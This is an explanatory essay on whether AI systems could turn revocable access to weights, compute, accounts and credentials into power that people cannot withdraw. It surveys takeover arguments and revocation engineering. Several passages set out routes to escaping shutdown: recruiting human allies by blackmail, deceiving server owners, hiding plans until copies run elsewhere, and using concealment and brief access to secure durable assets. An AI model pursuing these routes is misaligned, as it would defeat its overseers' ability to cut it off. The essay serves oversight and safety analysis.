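# Owned resources and revocable access as sources of AI power

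## The dispute over whether an AI system's resources are its own

An AI system that works for a company usually runs on somebody else's computers, writes from an email account somebody else registered, and spends somebody else's money. Researchers who study whether advanced AI could take power from people disagree about how much this matters. Sceptics hold that such a system owns nothing, so people could cut it off once it became dangerous. Their opponents hold that use is what counts, and that a capable system could turn its use of other people's resources into something they can no longer take back.

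*Stuxnet, not Skynet* gives the blunt, popular form of the objection as "Just turn the computer off, bro". It names Scott Aaronson, Michael Shermer and Noah Smith among the public sceptics who have found it inconceivable that a hostile machine intelligence could end the human race. A more careful sceptic grants that a system might be cleverer than any person, but asks what resources it would have to work with.

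Whether an AI system's resources are its own affects what a takeover argument has to establish. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to achieve complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, a system that controls a data centre nobody else can enter is much closer to such an advantage than an equally capable system that only has a login.

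The economist Joshua Gans put the point about starting positions into a small model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with the "paperclip apocalypse", a thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more paperclips. Gans observes that such a machine, when first switched on, has no special means of taking resources from others or protecting its own. It has to spend resources to gain that power. Once it reaches a power level s, it can take everything held by agents with less power than s, and it needs those resources to become powerful enough to take from stronger agents. A machine that owns a small amount of resources can build up power this way. If a stronger agent lent it those resources, the lender can recall them before the machine's first investment has increased its power.

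### Title, control and permission

A *principal* is a person or organisation that an AI system acts for and that can end the system's authority. An *operator* is whoever runs a copy of a model on hardware they own or rent. The same firm may be both. *Possession* is the ability to use an asset, and to keep others from using it, without needing anyone's continuing permission. *Delegated access* is the use of someone else's asset under a permission the owner can end. *Revocation* is the withdrawal of access. It is complete only when the system can no longer use the asset, so an email telling an agent to stop is at most the first step.

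People on both sides of the dispute tend to use "own" or "control" for legal title, practical control and permission alike, though any one of these can easily exist without the others. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) imagines a newsletter that software compiles, sends out and charges for with no human manager. If every record of the owner disappeared, title would become untraceable, but practical control would continue as before, with the software still publishing and collecting payments. Fagan also treats code on a server that one person uses exclusively differently from code on a large cloud provider's machines. If nobody can trace the owner of cloud-hosted code, he would generally give ownership to the first party to decrypt it and take custody.

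Legal ownership can also be clear without giving the owner practical control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a tutorial on national control of AI, argues that rights over models and data determine who formally controls them, but that running the models at scale takes electricity, water, land and fibre. A state might hold every relevant right but lack the resources to run the models.

Permission is also distinct from practical control, because computers check it only indirectly, through a *credential*, which is a password, token or key that the system accepts as proof of permission. Someone with a stolen password can therefore control a system without permission, while an employee whose account has failed cannot use the system despite being permitted to.

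Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing as ways a power-seeking system might get computing power, and treats the ease of doing so as important. The four routes differ in what they give the system. Renting gives delegated access, which the hardware's owner can end. Hacking gives control that lasts until the owner notices and manages to remove the intruder. Buying gives title to whomever the law recognises as the buyer, which in practice has tended to be a person or company rather than the AI system. Manufacturing might come closest to possession, but as Carlsmith notes, a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

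### What a purchasing agent has

Fagan explains why companies give purchasing managers discretion. A manager with orders to buy at a fixed price would miss a fall in the market, and no rule written in advance covers a supplier whose quality is slipping. Suppose a furniture maker gives this job to an AI agent. The furniture maker subscribes to a model from an AI developer, which runs the model on machines rented from a cloud company. The furniture maker is the principal and the developer is the operator. The agent's working resources are the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), computing power or "compute", an email account, a payment card and access to the supplier database.

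| Asset | Who owns it | Who can withdraw it | What the agent keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | The developer; the furniture maker can cancel only its own subscription | Nothing, unless a copy exists outside the developer's control |
| Compute | The cloud company | The cloud company, or the developer by stopping the job | Nothing that runs; files on other machines survive |
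| Email account | The furniture maker, through its domain | The maker's administrator or the mail provider | No mailbox; sent messages stay with their recipients |
| Payment card | The bank owns the card, the maker the money or credit behind it | The bank or the maker | No spending power; completed purchases stand, and the goods belong to the maker |
| Database access | The furniture maker | The maker's administrator | No further use; copied records survive wherever the agent stored them, and its edits stand until someone reverses them |

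On this inventory the agent possesses nothing. The last column still has a few entries because withdrawing access stops future use but doesn't undo past use: a supplier has read the email, a contract is in force, and a file sits on another server. Some of these effects could matter a good deal if a running copy of the agent could get back to them. No copy can run without weights and compute, whereas an agent whose card has been cancelled can still write letters, so those two rows matter more than the others.

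The parties in the third column also differ in how much they can withdraw. The furniture maker can shut down its own agent completely, but it cannot stop its competitors from using the same model. If it had instead downloaded an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone may copy and run, and installed it on its own hardware, it would be both principal and operator, and the developer would have nothing to withdraw.

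An agent possesses a resource if it could keep using it after every person who had ever granted it anything withdrew their permission. Suppose the agent used the card to prepay for a server under a name that nobody in the table could trace, and put a working copy of itself there. It could perhaps keep using the server for a while after they all withdrew permission. But the hosting company could still take the server offline, so the agent would only have delegated access, granted by a company that does not know who its customer is.

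### The case that borrowed resources keep AI weak

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) gives the fullest sceptical statement. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has more power because he can draw on what a large society has accumulated, not because he is cleverer. How much he can draw depends on whether he has a job, gets paid, is a citizen, and can get people to listen to him. Grace guesses that AI systems would absorb the written part of that inheritance better than people do. The rest consists of things that people grant and may choose not to grant to machines.

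Money is the clearest example. If people own the AI systems, they receive what the systems earn. An AI that writes advertising gains nothing from the sale, though it might add a line that serves its own ends as well as the client's. Grace sees no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs an advantage in money, allies and standing. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than the average income.

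The income figure is weak evidence because it compares individuals who all have bank accounts and legal rights and who cannot copy themselves. Grace's point about affordances is stronger, though she acknowledges that AI systems might still take power in the long run if nothing else changed, and that persuasive systems might talk people into handing it over. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

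Other critics of takeover scenarios point to the time and materials that weapons require. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out. Authorities can also freeze a machine's money or blockade any territory it holds, and a machine that ruled through a human figurehead would depend on the figurehead's loyalty. Defenders of the scenarios answer that a far better designer would need far fewer experiments, and that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne without holding office. Some did, but such an adviser loses that power when the ruler stops listening. Long projects are difficult for a system on borrowed resources, because a fifteen-year weapons programme requires that nobody cancel the lease in that time.

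Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the same link in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to the commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they do not assume that more capable systems become more powerful, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's reply, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, does not require superintelligence. He assumes that AI systems can do roughly what a person working remotely can do and that, for whatever reason, they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then considers how many of them there could be. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first such system would already have the hardware to run a great many copies.

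Karnofsky's figures adapt a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assume human-level AI around 2036. Training takes about 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts that at over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, until their economy was at least as big as the human one.

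The size of the workforce depends entirely on the ratio of the computing power used for training to the computing power needed to run each copy. If each copy took ten times as much to run, the same training run would give about 30 million copies. Karnofsky says that the report's central estimates for both quantities would make his figure larger. But all these copies run on the developer's machines, so in the terms above the whole workforce is delegated access. Karnofsky concedes that people could unplug the servers and that this would make things harder for the AIs. If the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers.

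Karnofsky's argument therefore needs a further step, in which AIs that are already numerous acquire property "safe from shutdown". He suggests several ways this could happen. The AIs might recruit human allies, through honest promises or blackmail, to rent servers and buy land in their own names. They might exploit security holes so that a company's servers seemed to be doing the company's work while doing something else. If they already operated weapons, they might defend a piece of territory. From this "AI headquarters" they could buy more property and build enough destructive power that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack some small countries. He thinks restricting AI to a small number of copies would not remove the danger, since a single system that broke into enough servers would find plenty of computing power for sale.

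Most of these routes do not give the AIs resources of their own. An ally who rents the servers can stop paying, so the AIs still depend on someone, though one who for now does not distrust them. AIs that use a company's servers by deception can do so only while the company stays deceived. Only the defended headquarters meets the definition, and it comes last, after a period when the AIs depend on access that someone could still withdraw. Karnofsky calls this part of his case "necessarily speculative", and it is much less secure than his estimate of the number of AI copies. He and the sceptics could agree on nearly all the facts about who owns what and still disagree about whether anyone would withdraw access in time.

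*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons to doubt that people could simply switch off an AI system. The first is that models run in corporate data centres that earn revenue, and companies are slow to shut these down. The second is that a system cleverer than people would hide its plans until it had code running elsewhere, perhaps on stolen computers or in the data centre of a rogue state. The argument about revenue applies even to ordinary systems, but the one about concealment assumes an AI that can already outwit its operators, which is a large part of what the sceptics dispute.

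### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His written answer, *Can’t we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that make any system harder to shut down, with examples mostly from outside computing.

Rapidity and imperceptibility both cause people to act too late. A flash flood arrives before anyone with the means to stop it can act. A coup that depends on treachery succeeds because nobody sees it coming. People may also see a system's power but miss the harm it is heading for. Robustness makes stopping the system itself difficult, because when there is no single point of failure, someone has to find and deal with every part. Software engineers build in robustness on purpose to keep services running, and Sourbut admits that he does not know how to counter it.

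Dependence makes people less willing to unplug a system. Closing a very large bank, for example, damages things that others value, and they will resist. Sourbut asks here who the "we" in the question refers to. Defence includes weapons and hacking, but also propaganda and legal protection, and the threat of using them may be enough. Expansion (he writes "expansionism") means replication and growth, as with invasive plants or computer viruses. He singles it out because it tends to produce the other five, and because compounding growth often goes unnoticed until it is too fast to stop.

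Enough of any one property can be sufficient. A large bank, for example, relies on dependence alone. Karnofsky's headquarters would need several properties in turn: imperceptibility while the AIs recruit allies, expansion as they buy hardware, and defence once governments notice.

Sourbut separates these mechanics from the question of motive, which is the subject of much of the technical literature on off switches. A system with an ongoing task will often do better at it if nobody shuts the system down, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown unless its designers have removed that reason. *Against Coercion* (2026) names people's ability to turn a superintelligence off as the primary reason it would take over, and proposes giving such a system inalienable legal ownership of its weights and compute. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, treats an AI agent's dependence on resources that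 others control as useful. Whoever controls those resources has leverage over what the agent does, even if it does not fear losing anything, because it cannot pursue any goal without compute.

Sourbut's six properties can arise without such a motive. He expected developers to build in robustness, and to seek rapidity and dependence as they compete for customers, whereas a system itself would have more reason to acquire imperceptibility, defence and expansion. He expected dependence to become a problem first, and thought emotional attachment to AI companions might matter as much as economic need. If the furniture maker had let go the last employee who knew its suppliers, its purchasing agent could become hard to remove without resisting removal.

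## How access is granted and how it is withdrawn

An administrator has to approve the furniture maker's purchasing agent before it can read the supplier database. A server that the database trusts then issues a credential, usually an access token, which is a string of characters that represents a set of permissions and normally has an expiry time. The agent sends the token with each request, and the database checks it before responding. OAuth, the standard behind most screens where you approve or refuse an app's access to your account, works this way. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, describes how developers now apply OAuth to AI agents.

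South recommends tokens that name both the person who gave the authority and the agent that uses it. Today many agents act under the person's own login, so the service cannot tell the two apart. This makes access clumsier to withdraw, because if the purchasing agent uses the purchasing manager's account, an administrator who locks out the agent also locks out the manager.

### Tokens that expire and keys that do not

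*Revocation lag* is the time between the first cause for withdrawal and the end of access. The credential's design fixes part of this lag in advance.

Many services check an access token by verifying its digital signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it. This is quick, but a cancelled token still passes the check until it expires. If a token lasts an hour and the administrator cancels it ten minutes after issue, it keeps working for another fifty minutes. The delay can be as long as the full hour, and it averages half an hour if cancellations happen at random times. Long jobs outlast such tokens, so the issuer often supplies a second credential, a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for new access tokens. The one-hour limit therefore holds only if the administrator also cancels the refresh token.

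The service can instead check with the issuer that each token it receives is still valid. Cancellation then takes effect at the agent's next request, but each request takes longer, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out. South suggests limiting the number of uses as well as the time, because a fast agent can do a great deal in an hour. At ten requests a second, an agent could make 36,000 requests with a one-hour token. Limiting the token to fifty requests would limit the damage even if the cancellation arrived late.

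An API key, the long password that one program uses to identify itself to another, often has no expiry date, so it works until someone finds it and cancels it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites, as they stood in September 2025, for keys that developers had published by accident. They tested candidates for 14 services with harmless requests, and 1,748 still worked. Among these were 283 keys to Amazon's cloud and 181 to OpenAI's models. Archived copies of the same websites showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average.

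The twelve-month average only approximates the revocation lag. It is too long because the sample leaves out keys that their owners had already cancelled, and too short because the keys in the sample still worked. The keys were also for software in general, though an AI agent may well use the same kind.

The researchers then emailed the owners, naming the service, the web page and the first characters of each key. About half of the exposed keys were gone from the websites within two weeks. Many of the emails went to generic addresses such as info@ and abuse@, so some probably never reached anyone responsible. Still, the researchers had already found the exposed keys, so the owners only had to read the message and act on it. Even after a key is taken off a web page, anyone who copied it can keep using it until the owner revokes it.

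### Agents that pass permission on

Suppose the purchasing agent delegates the booking of lorries to a second agent, run by a logistics firm, and gives it a narrower credential. The second agent may do the same with a third. If an agent delegates to five others, and each of those delegates to five more, there are 31 credentials to cancel instead of one.

How hard it is to revoke a narrower credential depends on how the agent made it. In one method, the agent asks a central server for a reduced token. The server keeps a record of the token and can cancel it later, but each request adds a delay. The token formats Macaroons and Biscuits allow another method, in which the agent adds restrictions to its own token and passes on the result without contacting anyone. This suits agents that work across many companies, but the original issuer may not know that the new token exists. South calls revocation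 in such systems a "largely unsolved" problem.

Access is also harder to withdraw when an agent has two sources of authority. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing permissions across organisations, describes a task agent authorised by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If the company withdraws the scheduling agent's authority and shuts down everything beneath it, legitimate billing work stops too. If the company leaves the task agent running, that agent may carry on with scheduling jobs it should have dropped. OAuth can cancel a token, but it cannot cancel the scheduling agent's authorisation of the task agent while leaving the billing agent's in place.

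One remedy makes access lapse by default. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme of "heartbeat-bound" credentials, in which each agent that has delegated authority must prove at regular intervals that it is still live. If the proofs stop, the credentials below that agent stop working, so nobody has to trace the 31 credentials. The length of the interval limits how long a cut-off agent can continue, but a network fault would presumably shut down legitimate agents in the same way. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) also favour time limits. They would tie each agent's authority to a responsible person for a fixed period, so that somebody is accountable for what the agent does.

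### Five steps, and where each goes wrong

To withdraw access, people have to detect a reason, decide to act, find every credential, invalidate them all and confirm that access has ended.

An agent's actions are harder to detect when a service's logs record them as the user's. South considers agents that operate a web browser the worst case, because they look to the website like a person clicking and bypass the controls that apply to programs. Even a clear warning has no effect until it reaches someone with the authority to act. An employee who notices a strange order at night may not be allowed to suspend the agent, and whoever is allowed to must weigh the interruption to the business against a suspicion.

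Finding the credentials requires a list, and many systems were built without one. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, let any program register with a server and receive credentials. South objects that this creates large numbers of clients with no link to a developer or company. The white paper recommends listing each agent in the company's central directory, as staff are, along with its owner and permissions. Software that removes departing employees' accounts could then remove agents too, although extending the relevant standard to agents was still experimental in 2025. The directory would not include a key that a developer had pasted into a web page.

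To invalidate credentials, a company must notify every service that accepts them. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol that lets one company alert others to a security event within moments, but it helps only where both sides have installed it. Global Token Revocation, a proposed standard command for cancelling all of a user's tokens at a service, was still a draft in February 2026, according to the reference list of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026). South adds that cancelling credentials is not enough if the agent's identity stays registered, because the dormant identity could later be used to regain access. The company must also delete the identity, and every connected service must remove it from its lists.

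People are most likely to skip the confirmation step because several other signs look like confirmation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that places a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider. Its controller sends a cancellation, gets a successful reply, revokes the agent's token and sees the program exit. Despite these signs, the queue still holds the message, and a worker on another machine can pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase. Timers, scheduled jobs, automatic retries or a second credential that the agent obtained before the first one ended can have the same effect.

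The proposed remedy first cancels the original permission at its source, so that nothing new can derive from it. Each outside service then blocks anything that still relies on the old permission and reports what it had accepted before the block. Finally, a coordinator compares the messages each service sent with those the others received, because a message in transit between two services appears in neither one's list of unfinished work. There are three possible outcomes: access has ended, access has not ended, or nobody can tell. If a service does not respond, the result is recorded as the third.

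Zhu and Wang tested this on their own small suite, with no real outside providers. A previously scheduled action still went through in two runs that only sent a cancellation and in one that only retired the permission at its source. The action did not go through in the two runs where the receiving service had also put up a barrier. These runs demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how often such leftovers occur in practice. The method also needs every service involved to cooperate. If a provider will not report what it has accepted, nobody can tell whether any leftovers remain. The barrier does not reverse purchases that have already gone through.

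### Where to cut

Cancelling credentials is the most precise way to withdraw access, but people can also cut it off at the account, the server, the network connection, the chip or the power supply. The speeds below are rough estimates of how quickly each method works once whoever controls it has decided to use it.

| Layer | Speed | What else stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The next request, or the token's expiry | Little else | Other credentials, queued work |
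| Account | Minutes, or longer where sessions stay open | Everything that anyone does through the account | Use of other accounts |
| Hosted server | Minutes for one job; months where the provider gives notice | Other customers' work, if the provider withdraws the whole model or machine | Tasks and copies elsewhere |
| Network | Minutes | All traffic on the connection, including remote repairs | The program, running in isolation |
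| Chip | Depends on designs not yet in general use | Every job on the chip | Stored weights, other chips |
| Electricity | Seconds, once backup power is off too | Everything in the rack or building | Stored weights, anything elsewhere |

For entries lower in the table, people need to know less about the agent's permissions and more about where it is running. Someone can switch off a rack without a list of credentials, but they have to find the right rack, and they take down whatever else is running on it. A physical cut also leaves delegated permissions in place. If the power were cut at its data centre, the purchasing agent would stop, but the logistics firm's agent would keep booking lorries until its own token expired.

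OpenAI routinely withdraws access to old models on its servers. In June 2026 the company gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 and o3 from its programming interface on 11 December. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), any program that requests one of them after that date gets an error message. Versions that customers have adapted stop working on the same day. The withdrawal affects every customer, including those who have done nothing wrong, which is a good reason for the long notice. It does not shut down the agents built on those models, since most customers can switch to a newer model by changing a line of code.

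Remote control of chips remains largely a proposal. In one design, a chip would run at full speed only while it held a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed. The licence would work like a short-lived token, and the issuer could withdraw access by not renewing it. The more modest Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would have required a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Verifying a chip's location would not by itself stop the chip from working. Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, argued in August 2025 that chips should not have a kill switch because hackers could use it too.

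### OpenAI and Cursor

Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a popular coding tool, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed withdrawing OpenAI's models from Cursor on 12 November, because the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided, for the sake of developers who used Cursor, but it would supply no new models in the meantime.

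OpenAI would have cut off only one customer, Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 per cent of the tool's traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Most developers could have kept using the models inside Cursor with their own API keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

The cutoff did not happen. On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that keeps the models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the newer GPT-6 family. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The agreement also includes stronger protections on the use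 of the models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic repeats a guess that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular outlet while it was building up revenue for a stock market listing, but says that nothing confirms it.

The planned revocation lag was 90 days from the completion of the purchase, but the actual lag has no end date because access never ended. OpenAI had identified a reason to revoke access and announced that it would, then reversed the decision before cutting off access. This dispute over contract terms is weak evidence of what the company would do if a model were causing harm, when it might not wait for a notice period to end. It is better evidence of how a provider treats a large commercial partner that it has openly said it does not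 trust.

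## What access is worth when it can be withdrawn

Cursor's owner never lost OpenAI's models, but for three months it could not count on keeping them. Access that might be withdrawn is worth less than secure access, even if it never is withdrawn. How much less depends on how likely withdrawal is and how long the holder needs the access.

### A steady benefit

The *revocation hazard*, h, is the yearly rate at which a holder loses access. If h is constant, the chance of losing access in the next day is the same however long access has already lasted. The chance that access lasts at least t years is then e^(−ht), and the average duration is 1/h years. At h = 12, for example, the average is one month.

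Suppose that access brings in a steady benefit of b dollars a year. A dollar that arrives at time t is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, where r is the annual discount rate. The holder receives that dollar only if access has lasted until then, so its expected value today is e^(−rt) × e^(−ht). Adding this up from t = 0 to infinity gives the value of the access:

V = ∫ b e^(−(r+h)t) dt = b/(r + h)

For an owned resource, h is zero, so the value is b/r. The table uses a benefit (b) of $1 million a year and a discount rate (r) of 5 per cent.

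| Hazard (h, per year) | Average time until withdrawal | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (possession) | Never | $20 million |
| 0.05 | 20 years | $10 million |
| 1 | 1 year | $0.95 million |
| 12 | 1 month | $0.08 million |

Even a small hazard of withdrawal greatly reduces the value of access. Access that lasts twenty years on average is worth half as much as possession, because the hazard then equals the discount rate of 5 per cent. The comparison also depends on how patient the holder is. At a discount rate of 50 per cent, possession is worth only $2 million, and access with a hazard of 1 a year is worth a third of that, compared with about a twentieth at 5 per cent. Possession therefore matters most to a holder with long-term plans, which is the kind of holder that takeover arguments are usually about.

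People seem to treat insecure property roughly as the formula suggests. *Discounting and Expropriation Risk* reports surveys in eleven European countries in which people discounted the future more when they faced a higher risk of expropriation. In parts of rural China, villages can take a plot from one household and give it to another. *Hazards of Expropriation* (2002) estimated this risk for individual plots in the north-east and found that farmers put less organic fertiliser, which improves the soil for years, on plots they were more likely to lose. This evidence is about households and farmers, and an AI system might have no discount rate in the ordinary sense. Nobody knows whether it would respond to insecure access by giving up on long projects or by trying to make its access more secure.

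### A single act

Some uses of access need it only once. If a task takes time T and fails when access ends, it finishes with probability e^(−hT).

| Length of task | Finishes at h = 1 | Finishes at h = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 99.7% | 97% |
| One week | 98% | 79% |
| One month | 92% | 37% |
| One year | 37% | 0.0006% |

At h = 12, revocable access is worth about 0.4 per cent as much as possession as a source of steady income, but a one-day task still finishes 97 per cent of the time. Revocable access is therefore a poor way to hold power over time, but it can be enough for a short act. These figures don't show whether such a short act could do lasting, large-scale harm.

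A fifteen-year weapons programme like the F-35 would have at least an even chance of finishing on borrowed access only if the hazard of losing access were no more than about 4.6 per cent a year, which means access that lasts nearly 22 years on average. This calculation assumes that an interrupted project is lost. A system that saved its work on another machine could carry on whenever it regained access, and might complete a year-long plan in a dozen pieces. Each time, somebody would have to grant it access again or fail to notice that it had taken access.

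### Several assets at once

Some agents need every asset in a bundle, as the purchasing agent needs both weights and compute. If separate causes end access to each asset, the bundle's hazard is the sum of the assets' hazards: h = h₁ + h₂ + ... + hₙ. The bundle's value then depends mostly on its least secure asset.

Suppose access to the weights has a hazard of 1 a year and access to the compute a hazard of 12. The bundle's hazard is 13, and at the same $1 million a year it is worth about $77,000. Making access to the weights perfectly secure would raise that only to $83,000. Securing the compute alone would raise it to $952,000, and securing both would raise it to $20 million. A stolen copy of the weights therefore adds little to an agent's position while the agent still has to rent compute to run it.

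Adding hazards overstates the risk when one decision ends several kinds of access. The furniture maker's administrator controls both the email account and the database and would probably close them together, so adding their hazards would count one decision twice. The combined hazard is between the largest single hazard and the sum.

Substitutes have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent can run on either of two rented servers, each with a hazard of 12, and the hosting companies decide independently. It keeps at least one server for time T with probability 1 − (1 − e^(−hT))², so it finishes a month-long task 60 per cent of the time instead of 37 per cent. The value of a steady benefit becomes 2b/(r + h) − b/(r + 2h), which is only about $124,000 because the agent soon loses both servers.

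Replacing lost servers helps far more than having a spare. If the agent could rent a replacement within a day on average, it would keep running for an average of about 17 months, and the value would be about $1.3 million. These estimates still assume that the two companies act independently. If one warning reached both of them, or if the developer withdrew the weights, the second server would not help.

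### Where a constant hazard goes wrong

The hazard depends heavily on what the agent does. A purchasing agent that does its job might keep its access for ten years on average, a hazard of 0.1 a year. If it then misuses the payment card and somebody notices, its access might last only another day on average, which raises the hazard to 365 a year. At that point the agent has a 96 per cent chance of keeping access for another hour but only a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for another day.

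An owner who has rarely withdrawn access from honest agents therefore cannot infer much about how long a dishonest one would keep it. But the higher hazard begins only when somebody notices the dishonesty. A year-long plan that looked like ordinary purchasing would run at the lower hazard throughout and finish about 90 per cent of the time. For a system with hostile aims, concealment could be more useful than speed, but the formulas don't measure how well a system could conceal its plan.

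The hazard can also depend on how much there is to take. Rodriguez Acosta (2017) models a non-renewable resource whose owner is at risk for longer when what remains in the ground is worth more, and for a shorter time when taking it costs more. By analogy, an AI system that built up a large, visible balance in a company account would give the company more reason to close the account. The system's owner might wait if switching it off were expensive.

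Investors in projects in politically unstable countries commonly allow for the risk of expropriation by raising the discount rate, which is also what adding h to r does. *Accounting for Sovereign Risk When Investing in Emerging Markets* objects that this hides the assumptions behind the risk, which is specific to each project and in theory belongs in the forecast of its cash flows. With an AI system, a single figure for h would hide whether people withdraw access at random, after misconduct or only when it suits them commercially.

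The most serious gap in the valuation is that it ignores the holder's ability to use access to obtain something more durable. Access with a hazard of 12 is worth about $83,000 as a source of steady income. Suppose the holder could use it for one week to obtain an asset that also yielded $1 million a year and that nobody could take away. The chance of keeping access for the week is 79 per cent, so the expected value of trying is close to $16 million. The low values in the first table therefore hold only if the holder cannot use access in this way.

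It is harder to say whether the agent can do so. Neither buying goods on the furniture maker's card nor renting a server under a false name would give it possession. If the week's work bought only access with a hazard of 1 a year, the attempt would be worth about $0.76 million, roughly nine times the value of the original position but far less than the value of possession. The attempt might also draw attention, which would raise the hazard while it was under way. In Gans's model, a lender who can recall resources before the machine's first investment pays off prevents this kind of exchange.

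### Residual control and hold-up

A person who can withdraw access can also threaten to, and may get something in return for not doing it. The formulas so far leave this out because they treat withdrawal as an event nobody controls. Economists study such threats in the theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves out. They define ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. Their simplest example is a publisher who hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. If the publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides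 whether it happens. The two will probably agree to print, since both can gain, but a printer who owns the press gets a larger share of the profit because they can refuse.

The furniture maker is in a similar position. Its subscription may fix a price and a level of service, but the developer owns the weights and decides anything the subscription doesn't cover, such as when to replace the model.

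Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as solely the right to exclude others from using it. They imagine a chef who could learn a cuisine, at a cost to himself of 100, to cook for a tycoon on a luxury yacht. The service would be worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give him 80, less than his costs, so he never learns the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper and split the gain equally. The chef then gets 120, so learning is worthwhile.

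This is the hold-up problem. Once somebody has put money or effort into something that only works with another person's asset, the asset's owner can demand a share of the return. People who foresee this invest less, so the damage can occur even if the owner never withdraws access. A company that spends months fitting its work to one developer's model takes the same risk as the chef.

Hart and Moore also conclude that complementary assets should be owned together, which fits the arithmetic of adding hazards. In a variant of their yacht example, the galley and hull are useless without each other, and the chef, the skipper and the tycoon can each make an investment that produces 240. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each keeps half of what his own investment produces, while the tycoon, who needs both owners, keeps a third. If the chef owns both parts, he keeps all 240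 from his investment, the skipper still keeps half, and the tycoon's share rises to a half. The chef and the tycoon then have more reason to invest, and the skipper has no less. Compute and weights are complements in the same sense, so an agent that secured only one of them would still have to reach terms with whoever controlled the other.

The theory is a limited guide to AI systems. Hart and Moore assume that the parties can see one another's investments and then bargain openly, but an AI system with a hidden plan would not bargain with anyone. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises such models more broadly for assuming perfect enforcement of residual rights. An asset has many attributes, and other people can capture some of them when measuring and policing use is costly. A cloud company whose machines run an unauthorised job has lost part of what it owns, though it still holds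 title to the machines.

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) argues that a firm may do better to give people access to a critical resource than ownership of it, partly because the power that comes with access depends more closely on making the right investment. A worker who specialises in a machine may become valuable to the firm without owning any of it. An AI system that had learned how one company operates could become valuable in the same way, but the company could still withdraw the system's access if it was prepared to bear the loss.

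### Zhang and Xu's model of delegation rights

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply the theory of residual control to AI agents that work inside people's online accounts. For example, a shopping site might let a customer search and buy by hand but object to her having an agent do the same through her account. Zhang and Xu call the authority to decide whether she may use the agent a delegation right. It is limited to what the account holder could already do, and she must be able to revoke it.

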